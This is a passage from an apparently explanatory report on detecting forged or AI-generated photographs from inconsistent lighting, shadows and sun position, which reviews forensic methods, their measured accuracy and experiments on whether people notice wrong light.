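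They then took pairs of people from everyday photographs and tested whether the lighting could show which pairs came from the same picture. The outline method's AUC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.73 for pairs of laboratory objects. This test was hard because an edge-detection program chose the outlines and because two people in different photographs may have been under similar light.

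The same paper offers an alternative that uses the whole object. On a matte sphere, brightness increases towards the light, so the average of the brightness gradients points towards the light in the image plane. The program discards very steep gradients, which usually come from a change of material or the edge of a shadow, and gives the rest equal weight. The median error on the laboratory objects fell to about 21 degrees, and a version with several extra measurements reached an AUC of 0.72 on the pairs of people. This is an improvement, but this version would still rank a genuine pair as more suspicious than a mismatched one more than a quarter of the time.

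### Faces and the problem of shape

With a three-dimensional model of the object, an examiner can use normals from its whole visible surface and recover all nine coefficients. Human faces suit this method because they have broadly similar shapes, and software can fit a general face model to a single photograph. Eric Kee and Farid used this approach in *Exposing digital forgeries from 3-D lighting environments* (2010). Their program fits the model, finds a normal for each pixel of skin and solves the linear system for the coefficients. It does the same for a second face and measures the correlation between the two sets of coefficients. A low correlation suggests that the faces came from different photographs.

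Fanfani, Bellavia and colleagues (2019) tested Kee and Farid's method in *FISH*, a paper that proposes a rival method. They used a standard set of laboratory portraits of ten people under 49 lights, which gave 2,205 pairs of different people in the same light, and added an equal number of pairs in different light. Kee and Farid's method had an AUC of 0.95 and caught 71% of the mismatched pairs at a false alarm rate of 1%. On real composites and genuine photographs of groups, taken indoors and outdoors, its AUC was only 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the rival method.

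Most of this fall seems to come from errors in the face model. For the laboratory portraits, the researchers had built accurate models from several views of each person and marked the facial features by hand. For the real photographs, a program estimated the shape from one view. *Towards Forensic Exploitation of 3-D Lighting Environments in Practice* (Seuffert, Stamminger and Riess, 2018) also tested the automatic process on other laboratory portraits, of 28 people under 64 lights. Even with lights 80 degrees apart, the AUC was only about 0.7.

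Seuffert and colleagues then looked for the cause with 12 computer-generated faces whose exact shape they knew. The method separated lights 60 degrees apart almost perfectly when it used the true shape, but its performance dropped sharply when it used a fitted model instead. Adding shiny skin or the shadows that a nose casts on a cheek made little further difference. Fanfani and colleagues got a similar result when they added random errors to computer-generated faces. Errors in the pixels' brightness had almost no effect on how well Kee and Farid's method ranked differences in lighting, but large errors in the normals clearly weakened it.

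Shape matters because shading alone can't determine both the shape and the light. Reversing the signs of $x$ and $y$ in both $L$ and $N$ leaves their dot product unchanged, so a dent lit from the left can have exactly the same shading as a bump lit from the right. A face model removes this ambiguity by specifying that the nose sticks out, but if the model's nose is slightly too flat or too narrow, the estimated light will still shift.

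Skin tone is easier to handle. If one person's skin reflects 40% less light than another's, all nine coefficients shrink by the same proportion, which leaves the correlation between the two sets unchanged. Patches such as lips and eyebrows do cause problems, so Fanfani and colleagues exclude them, along with pixels so bright or dark that the camera has clipped them. Their own method compares brightness directly, so it needs an explicit correction. For two people in one genuine photograph, its difference score was 65 without correction, 25 after dividing by each face's average colour, and 7 after also allowing for clipping.

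Hair causes a different problem because it hides the parts of the head that face upwards. The nine coefficients still give a brightness for those directions, which the program has extrapolated from the rest of the face. Seuffert and colleagues tried comparing only directions for which both faces had visible skin. This helped in some tests on generated faces but made little difference on real ones.

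The nine coefficients can also show whether generated faces have realistic lighting. In *Photo forensics from lighting environments*, Farid reports that the lighting on faces made by diffusion models differs significantly from that in real photographs. The lighting on faces from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, was nearly indistinguishable from real lighting. He also reports relatively large differences in lighting between people or objects in the same diffusion image, including the matte spheres he asked DALL·E 2 to draw. However, differences between group averages don't show how reliably the method would identify a single picture.

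For objects other than faces, an analyst can supply the shape by hand, marking which way the surface of a shoulder or car door faces at several points. The program then estimates the light direction in three dimensions from these marked directions, called normals. It can also repeat the estimate with slight variations to find a region where the light probably is. Matern and colleagues point out that this takes considerably more work and that the result depends heavily on the analyst's confidence in the normals. As with shadow wedges, the analyst's suspicions could influence the result.

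### Highlights in the eyes

The matte-surface model does not hold for glossy surfaces. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light, but a highlight appears where the surface acts as a mirror, with its normal halfway between the directions to the light and the camera. A program that treats a highlight as ordinary shading will therefore estimate the wrong light direction.

Johnson and Farid made use of this in *Exposing Digital Forgeries Through Specular Highlights on the Eye* (2007). The eye is wet and shiny, and its shape varies little from person to person. If $V$ is the direction from the eye to the camera and $N$ is the normal at the highlight, the law of reflection gives the direction of the light as

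$$L = 2(V \cdot N)N - V .$$

Saboia and colleagues explain how the method finds $V$ and $N$. The nearly circular border of the iris appears in a photograph as an ellipse whose shape depends on how the eye is turned towards the camera. The examiner marks points along this border, and the program calculates the eye's position. It then uses a standard model of the eye to find the normal at the highlight. Each eye gives one direction to the light. The program finds the light position that best fits all of these directions and calculates the average angle by which the directions miss it. A large average suggests a composite.

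The calculation is very sensitive to the position of the highlight, because tilting a mirror by one degree turns the reflected ray by two. If an iris about 12 mm across is 30 pixels wide in the photograph, and the front of the eye has a radius of about 8 mm, misplacing the highlight by one pixel changes the surface normal by about 3 degrees and the estimated light direction by about 6. In a group photograph the iris may be only 10 pixels wide, which would triple the error.

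Johnson and Farid tested the method mainly on computer-generated eyes. Saboia and colleagues tested it on 120 photographs, most of them over three megapixels and half of them composites of people. Its equal error rate was 48%, meaning that when it was set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine photographs and missed 48% of the fakes. Guessing would give 50%. Saboia and colleagues' own version also checks whether all the eyes point to the same camera position and whether the errors vary from eye to eye. It lowered the rate to 37%, which is still far too high for a newsroom or a court.

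Later researchers applied the idea within a single face. *Reflection Analysis for Face Morphing Attack Detection* (2018) deals with morphs, blends of two people's faces that can defeat identity checks. The method uses the eyes to estimate the lighting, predicts where highlights should fall on the skin and compares them with the picture. If a morph was made from portraits with different lighting, its highlights may not match the prediction.

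### How far apart two estimates have to be

Suppose an examiner estimates the light direction on two matte objects and gets results 15 degrees apart, with an error of about 10 degrees on each estimate. A single light could still have lit both objects, because a direction halfway between the estimates is 7.5 degrees from each, which is within the normal error.

The argument can be made more exact. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of

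$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14 \text{ degrees}.$$

Under a single light, the estimates would then differ by 15 degrees or more about 29% of the time, so a check that flagged every such difference would raise a false alarm on that share of genuine photographs. A difference of 60 degrees is more than four standard deviations and would almost never happen by chance.

In this calculation, "an error of 10 degrees" means that about two thirds of estimates fall within 10 degrees of the truth. Most published tests report the median error instead, and only half of estimates fall within that. The table shows how much this difference matters.

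| Accuracy of each estimate | Chance of a gap of 15 degrees or more under one light | Chance of a gap of 60 degrees or more under one light |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds within 10 degrees | 29% | 0.002% |
| Half within 10 degrees | 47% | 0.4% |
| Half within 25 degrees | 78% | 25% |

A gap of 60 degrees is strong evidence if the estimates are as accurate as Riess and colleagues' better results. But if they are only as accurate as the outline method's results on Matern and colleagues' varied objects, one genuine photograph in four would show such a gap. The figure of 0.002% is also not very reliable, because real errors that large don't follow a bell curve. A black T-shirt, for example, can produce an enormous error on its own.

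Riess and colleagues describe a composite in which the estimated light directions on two people were 47 and 5 degrees. Given the median errors of 7.8 and 12.6 degrees in their two tests, a gap that large would occur under a single light between about 1% and 11% of the time. Such a gap is a good reason to investigate the picture further, but it doesn't prove forgery.

Small gaps can also have a physical cause. Suppose the sun is at 45 degrees and one person is standing on pale paving that reflects light upwards at 30% of the sun's strength. Adding the two lights as vectors lowers the apparent source on that person from 45 to 30 degrees. Someone nearby on dark grass would get almost no light from below, so a perfect measurement of a genuine photograph would show a gap of 15 degrees. A white wall or a lamp near one of the people could have a similar effect.

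Shading is most useful for detecting composites whose parts were lit very differently, and it is a poor test of a well-made insertion. In Giroux and colleagues' benchmark, the best generator's median error was roughly the same as the outline method's under good conditions.

Even a rough estimate can help a shadow analysis, though. If the light on a person's shoulder seems to come from the upper right, give or take 30 degrees, the examiner can draw a 60-degree wedge from the shoulder in that direction. The wedge excludes five sixths of the directions around the object, compared with half for an attached shadow. Kee and colleagues used shading in a similar way in their combined test of 2014, where a weak estimate can contribute even if it is inconclusive alone.

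## Checking shadows against the position of the sun

Besides comparing shadow lines and shading across a sunlit picture, an examiner can check the shadows against the sun's position in the sky. The place, date and time determine that position, so the examiner can use a caption such as "London, midday, 21 December" to work out how long the shadows should be and which way they should point.

### From a caption to a shadow length

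Two angles describe the sun's position. Elevation is its height above the horizon, and azimuth is its compass direction. Li, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection*, give the standard formulas for both. They start with the declination $\delta$, the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. If $N$ is the number of days since 1 January,

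$$\delta = -23.44^\circ \cos\left(\frac{360^\circ (N+10)}{365}\right).$$

The time of day enters as the hour angle $H$, which is zero at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and changes by 15 degrees an hour. At latitude $\varphi$, the elevation $h$ and the azimuth $A$ (here measured from due south) follow from

$$\sin h = \sin\varphi \sin\delta + \cos\varphi \cos\delta \cos H, \qquad \tan A = \frac{\sin H}{\sin\varphi \cos H - \cos\varphi \tan\delta}.$$

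At solar noon in London (51.5 degrees north), the first formula reduces to $h = 90^\circ - \varphi + \delta$. This gives a solar elevation of 61.9 degrees on 21 June and 15.1 degrees on 21 December.

On level ground, the length of an upright object's shadow is its height divided by $\tan h$, where $h$ is the sun's elevation. In London, a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of about 0.96 metres at noon in June and 6.7 metres at noon in December. At an elevation of 45 degrees, the shadow is as long as the person is tall. The sun there doesn't get that high between early September and early April, so a midday shadow shorter than the person casts doubt on a caption that dates the photograph to winter.

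Captions give clock time, which can be far from solar time. Each degree of longitude shifts solar noon by four minutes, summer time shifts it by an hour, and the Earth's uneven motion around the sun shifts it by up to about 16 minutes. In Madrid in July, solar noon comes after 2 p.m. by the clock. An examiner who treated "noon" in a caption as solar noon would expect the sun due south and could reject a truthful caption.

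The calculation works less well in reverse, from a shadow to a date and time. The sun reaches most elevations twice a day, and it follows nearly the same path in late April as in mid-August. One shadow can therefore rule out a date, but many other dates and times will fit it.

### The horizon check

An examiner can check part of this geometry without a caption by finding the point on the horizon where the shadows of upright objects on flat, level ground converge. If the camera is level, that point is directly below the sun's image, or directly above the sun's projection point when the sun is behind the camera.

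The reason is that the top of an upright object is directly above its base. If the direction to the sun is $(D_x, D_y, D_z)$, the line from the shadow's tip to the top of the object runs in that direction, and the line from the tip to the base runs in the direction $(D_x, 0, D_z)$. Their vanishing points are

$$\left(f\frac{D_x}{D_z},\ f\frac{D_y}{D_z}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \left(f\frac{D_x}{D_z},\ 0\right).$$

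Both points have the same horizontal coordinate, and the horizon is at height zero when the camera is level. Changing the focal length $f$ moves both points sideways by the same amount, so the examiner doesn't need to know $f$.

In the earlier example with three objects, the shadow lines met at (500, −800). Suppose the camera was level, the horizon is at $y = 500$, and the objects' bases are at (300, 660), (600, 660) and (900, 667). The line from the first shadow's tip at (250, 700) through the first object's base moves 50 pixels right for every 40 it rises, so it reaches the horizon at (500, 500). The other two lines reach the horizon at the same point, which is directly below the sun's projection point, so the picture passes this check.

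This check catches the forgery that moved the first shadow's tip along its line to (240, 760) and so passed the shadow-line test. The line from the new tip through the base meets the horizon at $x = 396$, 104 pixels from the correct point. An examiner who clicked 2 pixels to one side of the original tip would shift the crossing by only 8 pixels.

The examiner needs to see where each object touches the ground. If the camera was tilted up or down, the lines of upright objects converge in the picture, and the examiner has to angle the line down from the sun to match instead of drawing it vertically.

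### What an unknown focal length costs

To compare the picture with a caption, the examiner has to turn positions on the print into angles in the sky. For a level camera, let $v$ be the vertical distance from the horizon to the sun's projection point, and $u$ the horizontal distance from the image centre to that point. The elevation is

$$h = \arctan\frac{v}{\sqrt{f^2+u^2}} .$$

In the example, the image centre is at $x = 500$, so $u$ is zero, and $v$ is 1,300 pixels. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the sun's elevation is 52 degrees. That is impossible in London in December, when the sun never climbs above about 17 degrees.

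Other focal lengths give very different answers. The table assumes that the picture is 1,000 pixels wide.

| Focal length | Width of view | Sun's elevation | When the sun gets that high in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 pixels | 71 degrees | 62 degrees | Mid to late June |
| 1,000 pixels | 53 degrees | 52 degrees | Late April to mid-August |
| 1,500 pixels | 37 degrees | 41 degrees | Late March to mid-September |

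All three are ordinary lenses. Uncertainty about the lens matters more than uncertainty about the lines, because moving the sun's projection point up or down by 100 pixels changes the elevation by only about 2 degrees. The examiner can still safely reject December, because the sun would be low enough only with a focal length of about 4,300 pixels, a telephoto view 13 degrees wide.

Focal length has this effect because it determines how much depth a patch of ground in the picture represents. If the camera was 1.6 metres above the ground, the first object is 2.6 metres tall at any of the three focal lengths. Its shadow, which points towards the camera, is 1.4 metres long at 700 pixels, 2 metres at 1,000 and 3 metres at 1,500. When the sun shines directly from one side, the object and its whole shadow are at the same depth, so the examiner can compare their lengths on the print without knowing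 the focal length. Pictures with shadows lying straight across them are therefore the best for testing a caption.

The file's metadata may include the focal length, but websites often remove metadata, and cropping can move the image centre. The focal length can also be calculated from a building with two visible walls at right angles. If the camera is level, the horizontal edges of each wall converge at a vanishing point on the horizon. The two vanishing points lie on opposite sides of the image centre, at distances $a$ and $b$ from it, and the focal length is $f = \sqrt{ab}$. For example, if both points are 1,000 pixels from the centre, the focal length is 1,000 pixels.

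A generated image had no lens, so an examiner can only estimate a focal length in this way, and the estimate may fail. In the kitchens that Farid requested from DALL·E 2, the perspective of the counter-tops didn't match that of the floor tiles, and no single focal length fits a picture like that.

### Testing captions with one shadow

Li and colleagues built a system that checks a photograph's claimed time and place using one upright object, such as a person, a lamp post or a tree trunk. The examiner marks the object's top, its base and the tip of its shadow. The program uses the focal length and the camera's tilt to work out the relative positions of these points in three dimensions. It then calculates the sun's position and compares it with where the sun should have been at the claimed time and place.

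The researchers tested the system on 200 smartphone photographs from 16 cities in China, Japan and the United States. The error in the sun's elevation was 2.98 degrees. They then paired the photographs with captions giving random false times, dates or latitudes. The system accepted a caption if the elevations differed by no more than 5 degrees and the combined difference in elevation and azimuth was no more than 9.4 degrees. It accepted 92.5% of the true captions and 8.5% of the false ones. The researchers chose these limits using the same photographs, so the results on new pictures would probably be somewhat worse.

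Checking the sun's azimuth requires the camera's compass direction. Phones record this, but a picture copied from social media usually lacks it. Using elevation alone, the system accepted 89% of true captions and 23% of false ones, which is probably the more realistic result for a newsroom.

A random false caption is often wrong by hours or months, which makes it easier to catch than a small lie. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest changes that would exceed their limits in New York:

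| Change to a true caption | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 16 minutes, from noon on 21 June | 40 minutes, from 9 a.m. on 21 December |
| Date | 13 days, from noon on 21 March | 48 days, from 9 a.m. on 21 June |

Dates are hardest to check around the solstices, when the sun's daily path barely changes from week to week. A false location had to be more than about 400 miles from the true one to be detected.

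The method also assumes level ground and a vertical object. Li and colleagues reason that a slope or a lean can shift the sun's estimated elevation by at most its own angle, but a few degrees matter when the sun is low. If the ground slopes down by 5 degrees in the direction of the shadow, the 6.7-metre December shadow in London grows to almost 10 metres.

Larger discrepancies remain significant despite all these doubts. In June 2017 a video of an explosion circulated, supposedly filmed in the Chinese city of Xuzhou at 16:50 on 15 June. The sun's elevation there was 29.1 degrees at that time. Li and colleagues didn't have the camera's data, so they estimated the focal length from the picture and allowed for a tilt of up to 10 degrees either way. The shadows still implied an elevation between 52 and 58 degrees. The video actually came from the city of Baoding and dated from April.

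### Estimates from weaker evidence

Many outdoor photographs don't contain an upright object with a complete shadow. In *Estimation of natural illumination from a single outdoor image*, Lalonde, Efros and Narasimhan (2012) combined several weaker clues: the sky, the brightness of walls, shadows on the ground, and shading on rounded objects. They added statistics on where the sun usually is, drawn from six million photographs. Their method estimates how likely the sun is to be in each part of the sky instead of giving a single position. According to Li and colleagues, earlier versions of this approach missed the sun's position by more than 22.5 degrees in half of the test photographs. The sun takes an hour and a half to move through that angle, so such a rough estimate can expose only a large error in a caption.

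Neural networks can use less obvious clues. *Deep Outdoor Illumination Estimation* (2016) describes a network trained on about 260,000 views cut from outdoor panoramas. On Lalonde and colleagues' 239 photographs, it was about as good as their method at estimating the sun's azimuth to within 22.5 degrees, and roughly 10% better at getting within 45 degrees. It performed about as well on 176 harder pictures, many without strong shadows, where the older method failed. Across the full test set, its error was below 45 degrees for 80% of images. That is accurate enough to light an inserted virtual object believably, but it is a poor basis for claiming that someone lied about when a photograph was taken.

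Some researchers test a photograph's claimed time directly. *Verifying Temporal Data in Geotagged Images Via Sun Azimuth Estimation* (Kakar and Sudha, 2012) assumes the location in the metadata is correct, estimates the sun's azimuth from the shadows, and compares it with the azimuth calculated for the claimed time. *Content-Based Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation* (Padilha and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to judge whether a photograph, a location, a satellite image and a timestamp belong together. The network was right 81.1% of the time.

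Shatwell and colleagues (2025), in *GT-Loc*, estimate the hour, month and location from the picture alone. Their network learns to match photographs with times and places, and it can use colour, brightness and signs of the season as well as shadows. They point out that working out the hour from the sun's position also requires the date, the place and the compass direction. A network can fill in missing information with what is typical, but a false picture can look typical too. A small lie about the time is probably hard for a network to catch because, as Shatwell and colleagues note, pictures from neighbouring hours or months often look nearly identical. Li and colleagues' geometric method should catch most one-hour changes to the claimed time if the picture has a clear shadow and the camera's data is available.

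### SunCalc and ShadowFinder

Journalists usually make these comparisons by hand with SunCalc, a free website that shows the sun's path over a map for any date. The user picks the place, date and time, enters an object's height, and reads off the direction and length of its shadow. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) demonstrates this with the Puerta del Sol, a square in Madrid, at noon on 22 November 2020.

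Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021), a guide from a group that investigates events using public sources, explains how to use shadows to work out when a picture was taken. The direction of a shadow gives the sun's azimuth, and its length relative to the object's height gives the elevation. Bellingcat notes that for a known place and date, any two of azimuth, elevation and time determine the third. An investigator with both angles can therefore check whether they give the same time. Finding an unknown place with SunCalc takes trial and error.

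Bellingcat's ShadowFinder automates the search for where a photograph was taken. The user enters the date, the time, an object's height and the length of its shadow, and the program marks everywhere on Earth that the shadow could occur. Bellingcat's researchers, quoted in HOLO's *New Bellingcat Tool Helps Investigators Geolocate Images* (2024), call the result a "ring of possible areas". The areas form a ring because the sun's elevation falls by one degree for every 111 kilometres travelled in any direction from the point where it is directly overhead.

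Both tools calculate the sun's position accurately, but Bellingcat warns that the measurements people enter are often much less reliable. The lengths must be real, or at least in their real proportion, which perspective can distort on a print. In the three-object example, the ring's radius would be about 3,100 km for a focal length of 700 pixels, 4,200 km for 1,000 pixels and 5,500 km for 1,500 pixels, so an investigator who assumed the wrong focal length could easily exclude the right country. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* guide also suggests using the program as a "What If?" tool to exclude possible locations. Entering the shortest and longest plausible shadow lengths makes this safer, because it gives a band instead of a thin ring.

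### A false caption and a fake picture

If the shadows in a picture don't match the sun's calculated position, the claim about when and where someone took it is false. The mismatch doesn't show who or what made the picture. The explosion video failed this check, but it was real footage with a false caption, and its shadows were consistent with one another. A generated street scene could pass if its shadows happened to match the time and place in its caption.

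Many generated images come with no stated place or time to test. A picture of an unnamed beach with no date is compatible with a very wide range of sun positions, so the examiner can only use internal checks such as the horizon check. If upright objects on clearly flat ground fail that check by a wide margin, the scene is in doubt regardless of the caption. An edited photograph with a truthful date will still pass if the edit did not change the shadows that the examiner measures.

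A recognisable landmark identifies the location even without a caption. London's sun never rises above 62 degrees, so a picture of Big Ben with the sun at 75 degrees would be wrong on any date. The direction a building faces can be even more useful, because the examiner doesn't need a focal length to see which walls are in sunlight. In London, a north-facing wall gets no direct sun from the September equinox to the March equinox. Even on 21 June, it gets direct sun only before about 7:20 in the morning and after about 4:40 in the afternoon, by solar time. A picture showing such a wall in full midday sun would be suspicious, though the examiner would first have to rule out a mirror-image copy and light reflected from a building opposite.

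### Whether generators obey a requested time and place

If generators ignored the sun's real path, an examiner would have a good chance of exposing their pictures when the caption gave a date. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none in which researchers prompted general-purpose generators with a place, date and hour and then measured the sun's position in the results. Giroux and colleagues' benchmark used indoor scenes, so it doesn't show whether generators place the sun correctly.

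*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) is the closest test. It asked five openly available models for pictures that included European landscapes in a given season, month or time of day, or on an exact date. Two people then judged whether each picture matched the request. No model got more than 75% of the landscapes right, but each produced only about 20 of them, and even the newest models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, were already old. Better-looking pictures didn't necessarily match the requested time better. Across all subjects, which also included animals, buildings, maps and artworks, FLUX.1 made the fewest visible errors but followed the requested time in only 38% of pictures, compared with 46% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

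These judgments are also weak evidence of whether the shadows are correct. A snowy field can pass as "January" even with the sun at 50 degrees, and a photo with the sun in the right place can fail because the field is green.

Researchers have also trained specialized models that take the sun's position as an input. Doğan, Hoh and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Altitude Guided Scene Illumination*, calculate the sun's elevation from coordinates and local time and give it to a diffusion model that makes synthetic camera images for developing self-driving cars. *DeepShade* (2025) describes a model that draws the shade around buildings from a base map and a text stating the sun's angle and the time. *ShadeBench* (2026) uses image-similarity measures to compare models of this kind with physical simulations. Someone who types "London, noon, 21 December" into an ordinary generator doesn't supply the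 sun's position, so the model would have to have learned from its training pictures how shadow length varies with the date.

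## Experiments on whether people notice wrong light and shadow

A lighting check is most useful when a picture's light is wrong and nobody has noticed. Psychologists and computer graphics researchers have measured how wrong the light can be before people notice, usually by changing the light on one object and asking viewers to find that object. Some studies report a threshold, the size of error at which viewers begin to do better than guessing, though most viewers may still answer incorrectly at that point.

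### Objects lit from the wrong side

In an orderly display, such as rows of identical cubes all facing the same way, people quickly spot an object lit from a different side. They don't have to think about light, because the odd cube's dark face is in a different place. Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2001), in *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, tested whether people can still do this in less orderly scenes. People did worse once the objects faced different ways, according to Lopez-Moreno, Sundstedt and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring the perception of light inconsistencies*.

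Lopez-Moreno and colleagues then measured how large a lighting error has to be before people notice it. In their first experiment, 55 people looked at computer-generated pictures of eight blob-like objects. The main light fell on seven of them from one direction and on the eighth from another, and viewers had unlimited time to pick the odd one out. They did about as well as chance (12.5%) until the two directions differed by more than 20 degrees. When both lights were in front of the objects, viewers still did no better than chance at 30 degrees. Errors were easier to see when the lights were behind the objects, which leaves more of each surface in shade. People with an artistic background got about 15% more answers right.

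Six of the 60 pictures had nothing wrong in them, but viewers still had to choose an object. They tended to pick the same one, probably because of its shape and a white patch on its surface. Paint can mislead viewers much as it misleads the outline method.

The researchers also photographed real toys and ornaments with the lamp in different positions, and swapped objects between the pictures. In one test, they replaced two of eight objects with versions lit from 30 degrees away and told 25 people that one or two objects were wrong. Only 36% found one of them, slightly worse than guessing. In another test, 60 people each saw pictures with one object whose lighting direction was off by 20, 30 and 40 degrees. The threshold for noticing it was between 30 and 40 degrees, higher than for the synthetic objects. None of these pictures had strong shadows on the ground or table, so the results apply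 to shading, not cast shadows.

### Buildings in the wrong sunlight

In *The Perception of Lighting Inconsistencies in Composite Outdoor Scenes*, Tan, Lalonde and colleagues (2015) tested whether these thresholds hold outdoors. They cut a building out of a webcam picture and pasted it into a picture that the same webcam had taken at a different time of day. They left any shadow the building cast on the ground as it was in the second picture. Five people judged 240 images as real or fake. The researchers showed them which building to check, then gave them up to ten seconds per image. The participants were right 68% of the time, but they called about 28% of the unaltered pictures fake.

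Accuracy varied greatly from scene to scene. When the researchers pasted a building lit by early-afternoon sun into a late-afternoon view, all five people noticed the mismatch in one scene and none of them did in another.

For more control, the researchers used a detailed computer model of Trinity College Dublin and the streets around it. They showed 14 volunteers three pictures at a time for up to eight seconds. Two had correct lighting, and the third contained a building lit by a sun in the wrong place. The volunteers had to choose the least realistic picture, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The sun's compass direction was wrong by 30, 60 or 90 degrees, or its height was wrong by 15, 30 or 45 degrees.

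Larger errors were easier to see on average, but there was no clear cut-off, as people noticed the smallest error in some views and missed the largest in others. Errors were most noticeable when the sun was behind the camera. The building's shape also mattered, because a small change in the sun's direction can move a whole flat wall from light into shade, whereas on a rounded object it only shifts the gradient a little. Tan and colleagues' volunteers easily saw some errors of 30 degrees. The paper's conclusion mentions that people seem insensitive to errors below 40 degrees, but that figure comes from Lopez-Moreno and colleagues.

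People were less sensitive to errors in the sun's height than in its compass direction. A picture captioned "London, December" could therefore show the sun far too high without many readers noticing, although calculating the sun's maximum height for that place and month would reveal the error.

### Cast shadows

In 2010, Farid and Mary Bravo tested whether people can compare the directions of cast shadows, using computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. According to *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, viewers almost always noticed when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two light positions on the same side of the room.

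A later series of online experiments used realistic computer-generated city streets. In the first, 102 people each judged four scenes with no time limit. The researchers highlighted one lamppost and asked whether its shadow was consistent with the others. In half of the scenes, they had replaced that shadow with one cast by a light further to the left or right. Participants accepted 75% of the correct shadows but caught only 46% of the wrong ones.

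Suppose viewers like these checked the 1,000 photographs in the earlier newsroom example, 50 of which are fake. Even if every fake contained a wrong shadow and someone pointed to it, the viewers would flag only 23 of the fakes, along with about 240 genuine pictures. About one in 11 flagged pictures would be fake.

Participants were more likely to notice a wrong shadow if it pointed well away from its proper direction in the picture. It made no measurable difference how far a line drawn from the shadow through the lamppost missed the light, though there were only eight wrong shadows to compare. So people seem to judge the angles of shadows by eye, without tracing lines back to the light as an examiner does.

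In another experiment, 109 people rotated the lamppost's shadow until they thought it looked right. They placed about half of the shadows within 10 degrees of the correct direction and 95% within 40 degrees. Accuracy again varied greatly by scene, with half of the participants getting within 5 degrees in the easiest one and only 15% in the hardest.

Rotating a flat picture of a shadow can give it a shape that no light would produce, which might have helped people find the right position. The researchers therefore ran a version of the experiment in which every shadow was one the lamppost could have cast. They asked 114 people to choose from 11 images of each scene. Participants picked the correct one 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

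The same researchers tested reflections, which follow a similar rule. Lines joining objects to their reflections in a flat mirror all meet at one point in the picture. When a street sign's reflection was out of line by about 1 degree, people did no better than chance. They were right 73% of the time when the error was about 3.5 degrees and the meeting point was closer to the centre of the picture.

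Results on altered photographs of real scenes were not much better. Live Science's *Duped by Photoshop* reports that people recognized photographs with an altered shadow as fake about 60% of the time, but could identify what was wrong less than 40% of the time. The second figure matters more to an editor or a court, because they need evidence rather than a feeling that something is off.

### Why shadow errors are hard to see

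People may miss wrong shadows because the brain discards information about shadows at an early stage. Rensink and Cavanagh (2004), in *The Influence of Cast Shadows on Visual Search*, measured how quickly people could find shapes in a display. Their results suggest that the visual system rapidly identifies certain dark regions as shadows and then discounts them, which makes their shapes harder to use. This helps people recognise an object, such as a chair, whatever shadow falls across it.

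People may also have had little reason to learn to notice inconsistent light. Tan and colleagues credit this argument to Ostrovsky and colleagues, who point out that people act on the light around them and gain nothing from checking whether it is consistent across a whole scene. Real scenes also rarely have inconsistent sunlight.

Even a viewer who is looking for errors has to work out which object cast which shadow. *The Perception and Content of Cast Shadows* calls this the "Shadow Correspondence Problem". An examiner has the same problem, but can zoom in, spend half an hour on the image and draw a wedge where the match is uncertain.

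### What people notice in AI-generated images

In most of these experiments, lighting was the only thing wrong with the picture. An AI-generated image may also have six fingers on a hand or meaningless lettering on a sign, so people can identify it without looking at the light.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this. On a public website, 37,568 visitors gave about 540,000 judgments between February and June 2024. They judged 149 real photographs and 450 images of people generated with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones.

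The researchers deliberately made the task hard. They selected the 450 images from more than 3,000 they had generated, and their averages leave out any image that more than 90% of visitors got right. In a follow-up, they generated 482 new images from some of the same prompts without selecting the best. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. A forger would probably also choose the most convincing of several attempts, so the results for selected images are more relevant here.

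The researchers randomly varied how long each image stayed on the screen. Accuracy on generated images rose from 72% after one second to 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after about five seconds.

The type of scene made a smaller difference:

| Type of picture | Correct on generated images | Correct on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
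| Close-up portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full figure | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Kamali and colleagues conclude that more complex scenes are easier to judge because they give a generator more chances to make a mistake. The table only partly supports this, since generated candid groups, the most complex type, were barely easier to judge than portraits.

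The researchers looked for mistakes in the 218 generated images that visitors had identified less than 80% of the time. They found functional errors, such as slack guitar strings, in 59% of these images and anatomical errors in 51%. Violations of physics, including wrong shadows and reflections, appeared in only 20 images, or 9%. The paper gives no separate accuracy for those 20, so it doesn't show how often people notice a wrong shadow.

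The 9% also doesn't measure the share of images with physically impossible light, because the researchers were listing errors they could see, and the experiments on lampposts and buildings show how much people overlook. For example, the shadows of Farid's DALL·E 2 cubes generally looked reasonable until he analysed them. However, many of Kamali and colleagues' images were portraits, which may contain no shadows that can be analysed this way.

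Visitors could also explain why they thought an image was generated. A language model sorted the roughly 35,000 comments; 61% mentioned anatomy and 15% mentioned violations of physics. Some comments about light were really about style. One visitor thought a picture was either AI-generated or staged because it was lit like a film set.

These results apply to generators from 2024. If newer models draw hands and lettering better, people will lose the clues they relied on most. Shadows would then matter more, but these experiments give no evidence that people would get better at judging them.

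### Errors that measurement can catch

People scored about 91% on the shadow judgments in *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026), which seems to contradict the older results. The size of the errors probably explains the difference. The wrong shadows in the 2026 test were mirror images, usually more than 90 degrees from the correct direction, and Farid and Bravo had already found that people rarely miss errors that large. The 2026 test also highlighted the object in question, but so did the lamppost experiments, so highlighting can't explain the difference. The human score comes from only three master's students, who each judged 80 scenes per task.

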